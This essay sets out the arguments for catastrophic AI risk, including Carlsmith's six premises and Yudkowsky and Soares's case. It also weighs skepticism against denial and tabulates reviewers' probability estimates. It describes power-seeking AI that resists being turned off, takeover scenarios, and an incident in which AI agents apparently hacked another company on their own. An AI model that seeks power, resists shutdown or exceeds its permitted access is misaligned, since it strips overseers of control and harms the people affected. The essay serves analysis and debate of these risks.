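# Partial skepticism and denial in debates over AI risk

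## What does the standard argument for AI catastrophe claim?

For more than a decade, some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Their argument has several premises and needs all of them to reach its conclusion. Many critics accept only some of these premises. This position is called partial skepticism when they give reasons for rejecting the others or thinking them unlikely.

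The word "skeptic" therefore covers people who disagree with each other. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts that the leading AI companies can build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, but thinks the attempt can still do damage. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published by Understanding AI, calls that kind of skeptic too complacent and expects progress over the next decade to be fast enough that people should take the question seriously now. Its doubts concern the later claims that superhuman systems would gain great power over the physical world and that nobody knows how to ensure that power is used well. Evidence that superintelligence was close would damage Newport's position but would be largely consistent with the Understanding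 AI article.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote the version of the argument that makes such differences easiest to locate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He chose that date because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true.

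The premises concern what he calls an APS system, named for three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request, but doesn't use the plan to pursue any objective of its own, is not an agentic planner. Strategic awareness means that the system's model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board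 game Go, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together.

The first premise, about timelines, is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Something can be technically possible but too expensive to be practical. People walked on the Moon in 1969, for example, but there is still no commercial passenger service there.

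The argument's next claim is that if APS systems are possible, there will be strong incentives to build and use them. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. In his example, people want tables, and the only cheap way to make one uses flammable wood. There are then incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer one that does not burn. Similarly, companies might want only the work that an APS system does, but find that planning and strategic awareness come with it. He gives most weight to the simpler reason that those properties are useful in themselves.

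The third premise concerns the difficulty of alignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment differs from incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock has made a mistake, whereas a misaligned one is like an employee who competently steals from the firm. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what they were asked and that badly designed containment was at fault. On his account, the behavior was unintended but did not result from misaligned goals.

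Not all misalignment threatens humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it serves. That could be very harmful, but people can step in and fix it. His concern is power-seeking, in which an AI system gains or keeps resources, access or influence because these help it reach its goals. The same system would be power-seeking if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take it offline.

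The proposed explanation for why a system built for some ordinary purpose would do that is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and resources. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to build a hospital and to someone who wants to sail around the world. Carlsmith notes that most people will never try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps because controlling those objects decided the game. This was a simple simulation, and nobody was trying to discourage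 the behavior. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim about what to expect by default, which could turn out to be false for the systems people build.

The third premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would meet in use, than to build ones that do seek power in this way but still look good enough to release. An employer has a similar problem, because it is easier to find a candidate who interviews well than one who will never steal under any temptation the job provides. The premise can be true even if safe systems are possible.

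A hidden fault does no harm until something triggers it. The fourth premise, high-impact failures, is therefore that some of the systems in use will encounter situations where they seek power in unintended ways, and that together they will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith compares that sum to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

The fifth step, disempowerment, is that some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. This goes much further than the previous step. Carlsmith takes it seriously because a power-seeking system would work against the cleanup, whereas nuclear contamination, though hard to remove, does not try to spread or outwit the people removing it. He counts the effects of all such systems together, so no single one has to take over. The systems also don't have to be smarter than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat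 all of us combined* describes AI systems of roughly human ability that come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

The last premise is that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. The term usually means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, and counts any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. Everyone might survive a loss of control and even live comfortably, but people would permanently lose the power to choose their future. Carlsmith's premise is about losing power by accident, and he allows that people might one day decide, with full knowledge, to share power with AI systems.

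### How the premises combine

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. If the vertical bar stands for "given", the calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The conditions matter because the premises are not independent. Trillion-dollar failures may look unlikely today, but they look much more likely in a world where unsafe systems are easy to build, tempting to release and in heavy demand. The fourth premise's probability is the chance of such failures in that world. Multiplying six probabilities that ignored these links would give the wrong answer.

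A critic can reject one premise without revising the other five. To use invented numbers, if all six premises have a probability of 80%, their product is about 26%. If the critic becomes convinced that alignment is fairly easy and lowers the third premise to 20%, the product falls to under 7%. The other figures can stay the same because, for example, the fifth is still the critic's estimate of what would follow if alignment did prove hard and large failures did occur. Someone else could lower the first premise to 20% instead, get the same product, and still believe that any APS system would be very dangerous.

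Carlsmith lists several problems with the method. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the total. The number of premises is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) condenses the argument to four steps: sufficient capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. The product is also a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind, since systems that don't meet his APS definition might also seek power. His own total was about 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

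### The shorter argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much more confident conclusion with a shorter argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and current understanding (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The claim is conditional and gives no date, although both men think someone will build such a system eventually. Soares attached the same conditions when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all.

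MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same argument. It claims that AI progress will not stop at the human level, since computer hardware is far faster than neurons and AI systems can help improve AI. It also claims that a superintelligence will behave as though it has goals. By this, MIRI means that the system will keep steering toward an outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win, not that it will have feelings. Long tasks in an unpredictable world require this persistence.

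Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Engineers build a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing it line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens this to giving a plant water and sunlight without knowing much about its DNA. The resulting system may pursue something that merely coincided with success in training. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but the result was a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste without supplying energy. MIRI adds that testing cannot establish whether a system's goals are right, because a system with no chance to take over is in a different situation from one that has it. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right the first time a system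 has that chance.

The final claim is that humans would lose to a superintelligence with the wrong goals. It would seek resources and security for whatever it was pursuing. It could harm people without hating them, because it would give them as much consideration as builders give the crabgrass on a construction site. Nobody can say how it would win, but nobody can predict Stockfish's moves against a human player either, even though Stockfish is sure to win.

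Compared with Carlsmith's list, this argument drops the 2070 deadline and treats incentives as part of the case for goal-driven AI. It also omits his separate stage of trillion-dollar failures, from which people might have learned. However, it requires AI far beyond human ability and a stronger kind of instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states that a wide variety of goals must favor strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity, and not merely strategies that gather resources.

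### Human misuse

A third form of argument concerns misuse and does not require misaligned AI. The system does what its user wants, but the user is a bad actor who turns new AI capabilities to something terrible, such as a biological or cyber attack. Hadshar takes the distinction between misuse and loss of control from the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Anyone making this argument has to show that AI will greatly increase what a small group can do, that a group with the wrong intentions will get hold of it, and that defenses will fail badly enough for the harm to become existential rather than merely very large.

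The user could also be a government or company seeking control. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, the prediction that whoever first creates sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. If the winner used that position to rule permanently and badly, humanity could lose its prospects without dying out. Solving alignment would not prevent this, and might give the ruler a more dependable tool. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate. Catastrophe could also come more slowly, with institutions giving up control bit by bit, without a rogue system or a malicious actor.

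| | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI required | APS systems by 2070 | Superintelligence, no date | Enough to multiply a group's power |
| Incentives to build it | Separate premise | Part of the case for goal-driven AI | Assumed |
| Misaligned goals | Needed | Needed | Dropped |
| Trillion-dollar failures along the way | Separate premise | Dropped | Dropped |
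| People who intend harm or domination | Not needed | Not needed | Added |
| Outcome | Permanent disempowerment | Extinction | Extinction or permanent misrule |

In conversation, people tend to combine all of these routes into one number, p(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and engineered pandemics to be likely can therefore have the same p(doom) as someone who expects the reverse. People also often give the number without a date or a definition. MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. One is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. The other, from April 2024, is a risk of more than 50% "of the existential threat", with no time period given. He could hold both views, since the figures may not refer to the same event or period. Carlsmith's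 total is narrower than a p(doom), because it covers only one route and stops at 2070.

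## What separates skepticism about AI risk from denial?

Someone who rejects one of these premises may have weighed the evidence for it or refused to consider it, and their conclusion alone does not show which. Calling that refusal "denial" is a serious accusation. People first used the term for the claim that the Nazi Holocaust never took place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), and "climate change denial" became common only around 2005. In both cases the evidence against the deniers is overwhelming.

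"Skepticism" is also ambiguous. It can mean a philosopher's method of doubting what everyone takes for granted, or the work of debunking pseudoscience, but people who reject climate science also call themselves climate skeptics. We therefore can't learn much about whether someone is a skeptic or a denier from what they call themselves.

### Criteria from the study of science denial

A list of five tactics used by deniers, from a public health paper, is a useful starting point. In *Denialism*, Diethelm and McKee (2009) describe denialism as the use of rhetoric to create the appearance of a legitimate debate where there is none, with the goal of rejecting something on which scientists agree. Deniers combine some or all of the five tactics, and many of the paper's examples come from the tobacco industry.

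One tactic deniers use is to allege a conspiracy and treat agreement among scientists as evidence of collusion. Another is to present fake experts. In the 1980s an executive at Philip Morris planned to recruit friendly scientists, known as "Whitecoats", to dispute the evidence on second-hand smoke, and the industry hid its links to the front organizations involved. Deniers also cite evidence selectively. Campaigners against vaccination kept citing a paper about 12 children with autism after 10 of its 13 authors had retracted the suggested link to a vaccine.

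The fourth tactic is to demand more than research can deliver. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not count as strong enough evidence of causation. An odds ratio compares the odds of illness in people exposed to something with the odds in people who were not, so the standard would have dismissed any hazard that did not more than double the odds. The last tactic is misrepresentation and bad logic. Some defenders of smoking argued as if second-hand smoke had to cause every disease on a list or none of them, so that doubt about breast cancer would rule out the rest. Someone could make a similar mistake about AI by treating doubt about rogue systems as a reason to dismiss the risk of human misuse.

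The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a similar list in 2017, which Pigliucci (2021) summarizes in *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience*. For Hansson, a claim is pseudoscientific if it concerns a scientific matter, is too unreliable to trust, and has proponents who try to make it look highly reliable. Denialism is the kind of pseudoscience that attacks an established theory, whereas astrology and homeopathy promote theories of their own. Hansson finds four bad habits that recur in pseudoscience: picking out favorable cases, ignoring refutations, inventing controversies, and setting standards of proof that the other side cannot meet. Creationists set such a standard when they ask for an experiment showing the origin of a whole class of animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, invented controversies are mainly a tool of denial. Promoters of astrology and homeopathy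 tend to present their theories as compatible with mainstream science. Hansson also lists ten social features, including lack of expertise and vitriolic attacks on scientists.

Pigliucci notes that individual scientists also pick favorable cases and ignore awkward evidence, but that the scientific community mostly keeps such faults in check. So one bad argument doesn't make someone a denier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a paleontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the paleontologist will discuss objections and probably give way if they are strong enough, while the creationist will avoid them.

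Together, these accounts suggest that rejecting a claim is denial only when two conditions hold. Researchers must have settled the claim with evidence that outsiders can check, and the person rejecting it must be shielding that rejection from evidence, for instance by raising the standard of proof each time someone meets it. Someone who rejects a settled claim but listens to corrections is therefore mistaken, not in denial, and arguing badly about an open question is not denial either.

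Diethelm and McKee advise scientists to respond to denial by exposing the denier's tactics instead of debating the subject. That makes sense when there is nothing left to debate. But if people mistake an honest critic for a denier and respond this way, nobody answers the criticism.

### Doubts about the trend, the cause and the impact

Even in climate science, critics of the consensus reject different things. In 2004 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf divided them into three groups, in a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf*. Trend skeptics deny that the world is warming. Attribution skeptics accept the warming but think it has natural causes. Impact skeptics think the warming is harmless or even good. He added that these groups quarrel with each other, sometimes ferociously.

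*Uncertain Climate* (Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, 2011) applied Rahmstorf's division to the British public, using interviews with 1,822 people in early 2010. Doubts about the impact of climate change were fairly common, and doubts about the trend or its cause were much rarer. However, people who had one kind of doubt tended to have the others. Rahmstorf designed the categories for the arguments of an organized movement, and the public may not separate the issues so neatly. Many people may also be unsure rather than opposed. The respondents most certain of their views mostly accepted climate change.

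The same division works for AI, up to a point. A trend skeptic doubts that AI is on course to become dangerously capable, as Newport doubts that the leading companies can build superintelligence. An attribution skeptic accepts that AI systems cause harm but doubts that the systems' own goals are the cause. LeCun took this position on the break-in at Hugging Face, which he blamed on badly designed containment. An impact skeptic accepts that very capable AI is coming but doubts that it would lead to catastrophe. The Understanding AI article, which predicts fast progress, is close to this view.

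Attribution skepticism has different practical consequences for AI than for climate, though. Cutting emissions would not stop global warming if its causes were natural, but if careless companies explain the harm from AI, there may be a stronger case for controlling them. An attribution skeptic about AI can therefore want more regulation than someone who worries about rogue systems. The division also leaves out people whose doubts make them more worried. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for a person who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe.

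### Which AI claims are settled enough to deny

There is also much less expert agreement about an AI catastrophe than about climate change. Poortinga and colleagues cite research showing that 97–98% of the most actively publishing climate researchers support the main tenets of human-caused climate change. Climate science also makes forecasts, and some of them are very well supported, so the gap can't be explained just by saying that an AI catastrophe lies in the future and that nobody can deny a forecast.

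Rahmstorf (2008), in *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, separates the claim that emissions will cause significant warming from the claim that people have already changed the climate. The first claim does not depend on the second. Even if natural variation had hidden all human influence so far, scientists would still expect warming, because they know that carbon dioxide is rising, that people are causing the rise, and that the gas traps heat. The question still open to legitimate debate is climate sensitivity, or how much warming would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled. The consensus range was 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

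That debate has numbers in it that anyone can check. The physicist Richard Lindzen argued that the world had warmed far less than the consensus implied. Rahmstorf replied that Lindzen had left out the heat going into the oceans. Greenhouse gases were adding 2.6 watts per square meter to the Earth's heat balance, but the oceans were absorbing 0.6 of that. Doubling carbon dioxide would add 3.7 watts, and the observed warming was 0.8°C. Assuming, as Lindzen did for the sake of argument, that greenhouse gases caused all of it:

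Climate sensitivity ≈ 0.8°C × 3.7 / (2.6 − 0.6) ≈ 1.5°C

This estimate is at the bottom of the consensus range. Subtracting another watt for the cooling effect of smog particles gives about 3°C. The original objection was a normal part of science, but repeating it for years without mentioning the oceans would look more like denial.

AI researchers have no equivalent of climate sensitivity. Nobody can measure how much a given increase in capability adds to the chance of losing control. Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate of the risk within a year, and Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of catastrophe than he is. The argument for catastrophe also combines several kinds of claim, only some of which are settled.

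| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it | Could rejecting it be denial in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Records of what happened | Yes |
| Inference | They did so because they had misaligned goals | Experiments that separate this from other explanations | Not yet |
| Forecast | By 2070, power-seeking AI will have permanently disempowered nearly everyone | Well-tested theory, or waiting | No |
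| Value judgment | A comfortable future without human control would be a catastrophe | Not evidence alone | No |

"Denial" could therefore properly apply to someone who insists, whatever the records show, that AI systems never do anything their developers did not intend. It could also apply to someone who says AI does no harm at all, or who refuses to accept abilities that existing systems have repeatedly shown. It doesn't apply to a low p(doom), or to LeCun's explanation of the hacking, because he accepts that the hacking happened. A sentence such as "AI is not an existential risk" could be used to make any of the four kinds of claim, so it helps to ask which one the speaker means.

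The standard of proof also matters. A critic who will believe in AI takeover only after one has happened is asking for evidence that would arrive too late to be useful. It is more reasonable to ask for signs of power-seeking in systems people actually use, rather than only in a game of hide-and-seek. Researchers could find such evidence, or look hard and fail to find it.

Proponents should meet the same standard. MIRI could be right that good behavior in tests cannot show that a system has the right goals. But a proponent who counts every failure as evidence of danger, and no success as evidence of safety, has a theory that tests can only confirm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this in a list of warning signs for pseudoscience. Proponents can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk.

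Any judgment about whether a view is skepticism or denial is also temporary. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but claiming today that it is more than a very useful approximation would be pseudoscientific. Expert opinion on AI has changed too. In 2009, a panel of the AAAI, a society of AI researchers, was skeptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. If denial meant only disagreeing with experts, the label would have fit people who worried about AI better than it fit skeptics at the time.

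### Two surveys of AI risk skepticism

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most direct attempt to apply the language of science denial to AI risk. Adapting Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, he defines AI risk denial as the dismissal of, or unwarranted doubt about, a scientific consensus on AI risk. He calls denying the risk from existing systems "pure denialism". For future superintelligence, he thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word, because the evidence is weaker and there is no such system to test. His distinction is close to the one between observed facts and forecasts.

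He then stretches the term to include implicit denial, in which people accept the science but do not act on it. On this definition, a researcher who agreed with all six of Carlsmith's premises and went on studying something else could be a denier. He also likens a sudden jump to superintelligence to a global temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week, a comparison that conveys how bad the jump would be but gives no evidence that it is likely.

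The consensus on AI risk is also weaker than the one on climate. Yampolskiy's evidence for it is open letters with thousands of signatures and the growth of research centers. These show wide agreement that AI safety deserves attention and money, but people can support that while thinking catastrophe unlikely. He also refers to the consensus of "the AI Safety community", but people often join that community because they are already worried. The 97–98% figure is for the climate researchers who publish most actively, and a person can study the climate without being worried about it.

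Yampolskiy lists more than 30 objections to AI risk, from "Superintelligence is Impossible" to "We can Always just Turn it Off". He also describes the people who raise them as non-experts, experts in the wrong branch of AI, professional skeptics, people who have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument for AI risk, and people with a financial interest or a bias. He has no category for a well-informed researcher who has read the best arguments and still finds them unconvincing.

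Two years later, a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), defined a denialist as someone who dismisses the idea that AI is dangerous, and a skeptic as someone who accepts that it could do harm but questions how much. This distinction is sensible, but the survey instead sorts the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion".

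That section cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who estimated a 90% chance of things going well by default. This leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, twice Carlsmith's first estimate, although the two figures measure different things. It is odd that a catalog of errors includes Shah's views when a similar number from Carlsmith is a reason for concern.

The survey also discusses an objection from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, that doomsday scenarios require a long chain of events and that breaking any link would prevent the outcome. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful and could be disastrous in the wrong hands. But for a single route to catastrophe, Shermer's argument has the same structure as Carlsmith's multiplication. Misuse is a different route, which is a good reason not to treat one chain as the total risk,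 but it doesn't show that any link in that chain is hard to break.

Both surveys are open to an obvious objection, which is that they treat disagreement as a defect to be fixed. Yampolskiy says he wants to find interventions that might reduce skepticism, at least among AI researchers. Someone with that aim has little reason to separate good objections from bad ones, since success means having fewer of both. A skeptic could write the reverse survey and sort worried people by their careers, their taste in science fiction or their fear of death. It might be accurate about some of them, but it would not be evidence about whether alignment is difficult. Eurozine's *Unreasonable doubt* raises a similar concern about a book by the journalist Michael Specter, which extends "denialism" to campaigns against genetically modified food and in favor of alternative medicine. There is pseudoscience in those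 areas, but applying the term so broadly can leave less room for debate.

The surveys are better when they answer the skeptics' arguments. Many critics say that superintelligence is too far away to be worth studying. Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop, and that superintelligence might arrive sooner than expected. This is a reasonable case for starting safety research now, even for someone who expects a long wait. Yampolskiy also describes the skeptics as smart and ethical, and admits that he would benefit from the growth of his own field.

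### Denying what AI can do

Other writers use "AI denial" differently, to mean refusing to accept how capable AI is becoming. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and technology executive, popularized this meaning in an essay called "The rise of AI denialism", and made much the same argument in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. After the mixed reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, many commentators said that AI progress was slowing, that the industry was a bubble, and that its output was "slop". Rosenberg thinks the public accepted these claims because the alternative is frightening. He writes that denial is the first stage of grief, and that people are grieving in advance for the loss of their position as the most intelligent beings on Earth.

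In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes denialists as people who reject claims about what AI can do. His examples include articles that dismiss AI as incompetent. Mounk has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, and he thinks that underestimating AI will leave people less prepared for its risks. For example, he expects AI agents to read people's emotions and use what they learn to manipulate them.

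Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy use "denialist" for almost the opposite kind of person, someone who thinks AI has great promise and that its benefits far outweigh its dangers. Their definition, but not Rosenberg's, could cover someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and is sure that it will be kind. Only Rosenberg's could cover a critic who thinks chatbots are unreliable and already harmful. Low capability might make a takeover less likely, but a hospital or a court could still do a lot of damage by trusting a bad system.

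Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied to Rosenberg in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He complains that Rosenberg begins with denialism, the rejection of established facts, and moves to denial as an emotional reaction. The two are different, and a comforting claim can still be true. Stevens also points out that Rosenberg does not name any of the people he accuses. He accepts that there could be real AI denialists, and suggests that they would say things like "AI systems never improve". Most critics make narrower complaints, which he thinks deserve an answer.

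Rosenberg has the stronger factual case against anyone who says that AI is not improving. He is less convincing when he argues that AI is not a bubble. He cites a survey in which 85% of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to do so again the next year. But heavy investment also occurs in bubbles, so it does not rule one out. The technology could be powerful and its investors could still lose money. Calling AI output "slop" is partly a judgment of taste, so rising test scores do not disprove it.

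The psychological explanation is also too easy to use, because either side can explain away the other's view without showing whether AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth and that some may therefore reject information about it even if it is true. This may well happen, but someone else could say that predicting the end of the world makes people feel important.

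### Doubt and alarm as tactics

Doubt is sometimes a tactic. In 2018 Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims to understand, from politicized skepticism, which serves some other purpose. He thought most skepticism about superintelligence was still honest debate, but that large companies could have a strong profit motive to politicize it and avoid regulation. He cited the tobacco industry as one precedent. The subject's uncertainty and the many sincere skeptics they could quote would help these companies.

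An observer would need evidence to tell skepticism from denial. With tobacco, that evidence includes internal documents, front organizations with hidden funding, and a rule about odds ratios that favored the company promoting it. A similar case in AI might involve a company that secretly paid for doubtful studies, or that told the public a risk was negligible while telling its own staff otherwise. A skeptic's employment at an AI company is a reason to look for such evidence, but it isn't enough to show denial.

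AI companies may also gain from alarm. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision-making. He begins with a December 1953 meeting in New York where American cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than directly fight findings that smoking was harmful. In his view, AI executives delay regulation in a new way, by drawing attention to possible future dangers and away from existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that they also present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built.

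His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of an open letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Earlier government documents, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

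This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits others. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors, so the moratorium's failure does not prove that the signatories were insincere. Politicians may have started to worry because AI had visibly improved. The argument for catastrophe is also older than the alleged strategy. Carlsmith published his version in 2021, and MIRI had been making the case for many years before that, so executives could have exploited the argument in 2023 but did not invent it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is less likely than executives separately noticing that the story worked.

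Even if he is right about their motives, it does not follow that the danger is imaginary. A self-interested warning is weak evidence, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. An executive who profits from alarm would warn of danger 90% of the time, whether or not it was real. An independent expert would warn 90% of the time if the danger was real and 30% if it was not.

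After the executive's warning: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

After the expert's warning: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

The listener should ignore the executive and keep the estimate at 10%. Lowering it would make sense only if executives were more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones. The same reasoning applies to an executive who profits from reassuring people. AI companies can have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, so a listener can't tell which of their statements are true just from knowing that they want money.

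Tobacco is another example. The companies' motives help explain why they kept denying that smoking causes disease, but medical research showed they were wrong. Stevens, a smaller example, has written extensively in support of intelligent design, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a version of creationism and mainly a form of science denial. A reader might reasonably distrust him on biology, but he is right that calling critics denialists does not answer their arguments.

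## Which premises do critics reject, and by how much?

Answering a critic starts with knowing which premise the critic rejects. Carlsmith's report is unusually useful for this because his employer, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers to give their own odds for his six premises. Twelve of the reviews, from 2021 to 2023, are public. Five of those reviewers put the overall risk above Carlsmith's 5%, and seven put it below. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the split doesn't show what experts in general believe, but the individual odds show which premises informed people disagree about.

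### The reviewers' odds

Carlsmith gave 65% to the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, based on his own forecast of AI progress and on expert opinion. He gave 80% to strong incentives to build them, and his doubt was mainly that collections of specialized programs might do most of the work instead. He gave only 40% to alignment being difficult, because he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, even though a perfectly safe system would be very hard to make. He put 65% on trillion-dollar failures because developers differ so much in caution, and 40% on those failures growing into permanent human disempowerment. He gave 95% to the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he hadn't thought about it very much.

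When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are mostly people who worry about it. More broadly, Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts offer their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence on which to base any such estimate. A difference between 2% and 4% therefore means very little, but a fivefold or tenfold difference on a single premise shows what two people would need to argue about.

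The table below gives the probabilities that Carlsmith and seven reviewers assigned to each premise. Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo have written about the future of AI, and Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team. The probability for each premise assumes that the premises to its left are true. The last column gives each person's stated overall probability, which may not equal the product of the other columns.

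| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
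| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is about three million times the lowest, but the table shows a lot of agreement on individual premises. Four of the seven reviewers gave incentives the same 80% as Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner also matched him on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he had more doubts about the other three premises. He thought that APS systems would probably take longer to develop, that people could correct most failures, and that AI systems which did take over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

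Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and that losing control to them would be a catastrophe. His overall risk estimate is tiny mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Replacing his 0.1% with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his overall estimate 400-fold, but only to about 0.009%. Garfinkel also disagreed with Carlsmith most about alignment difficulty, but he gave it 15%, far more than Thorstad did.

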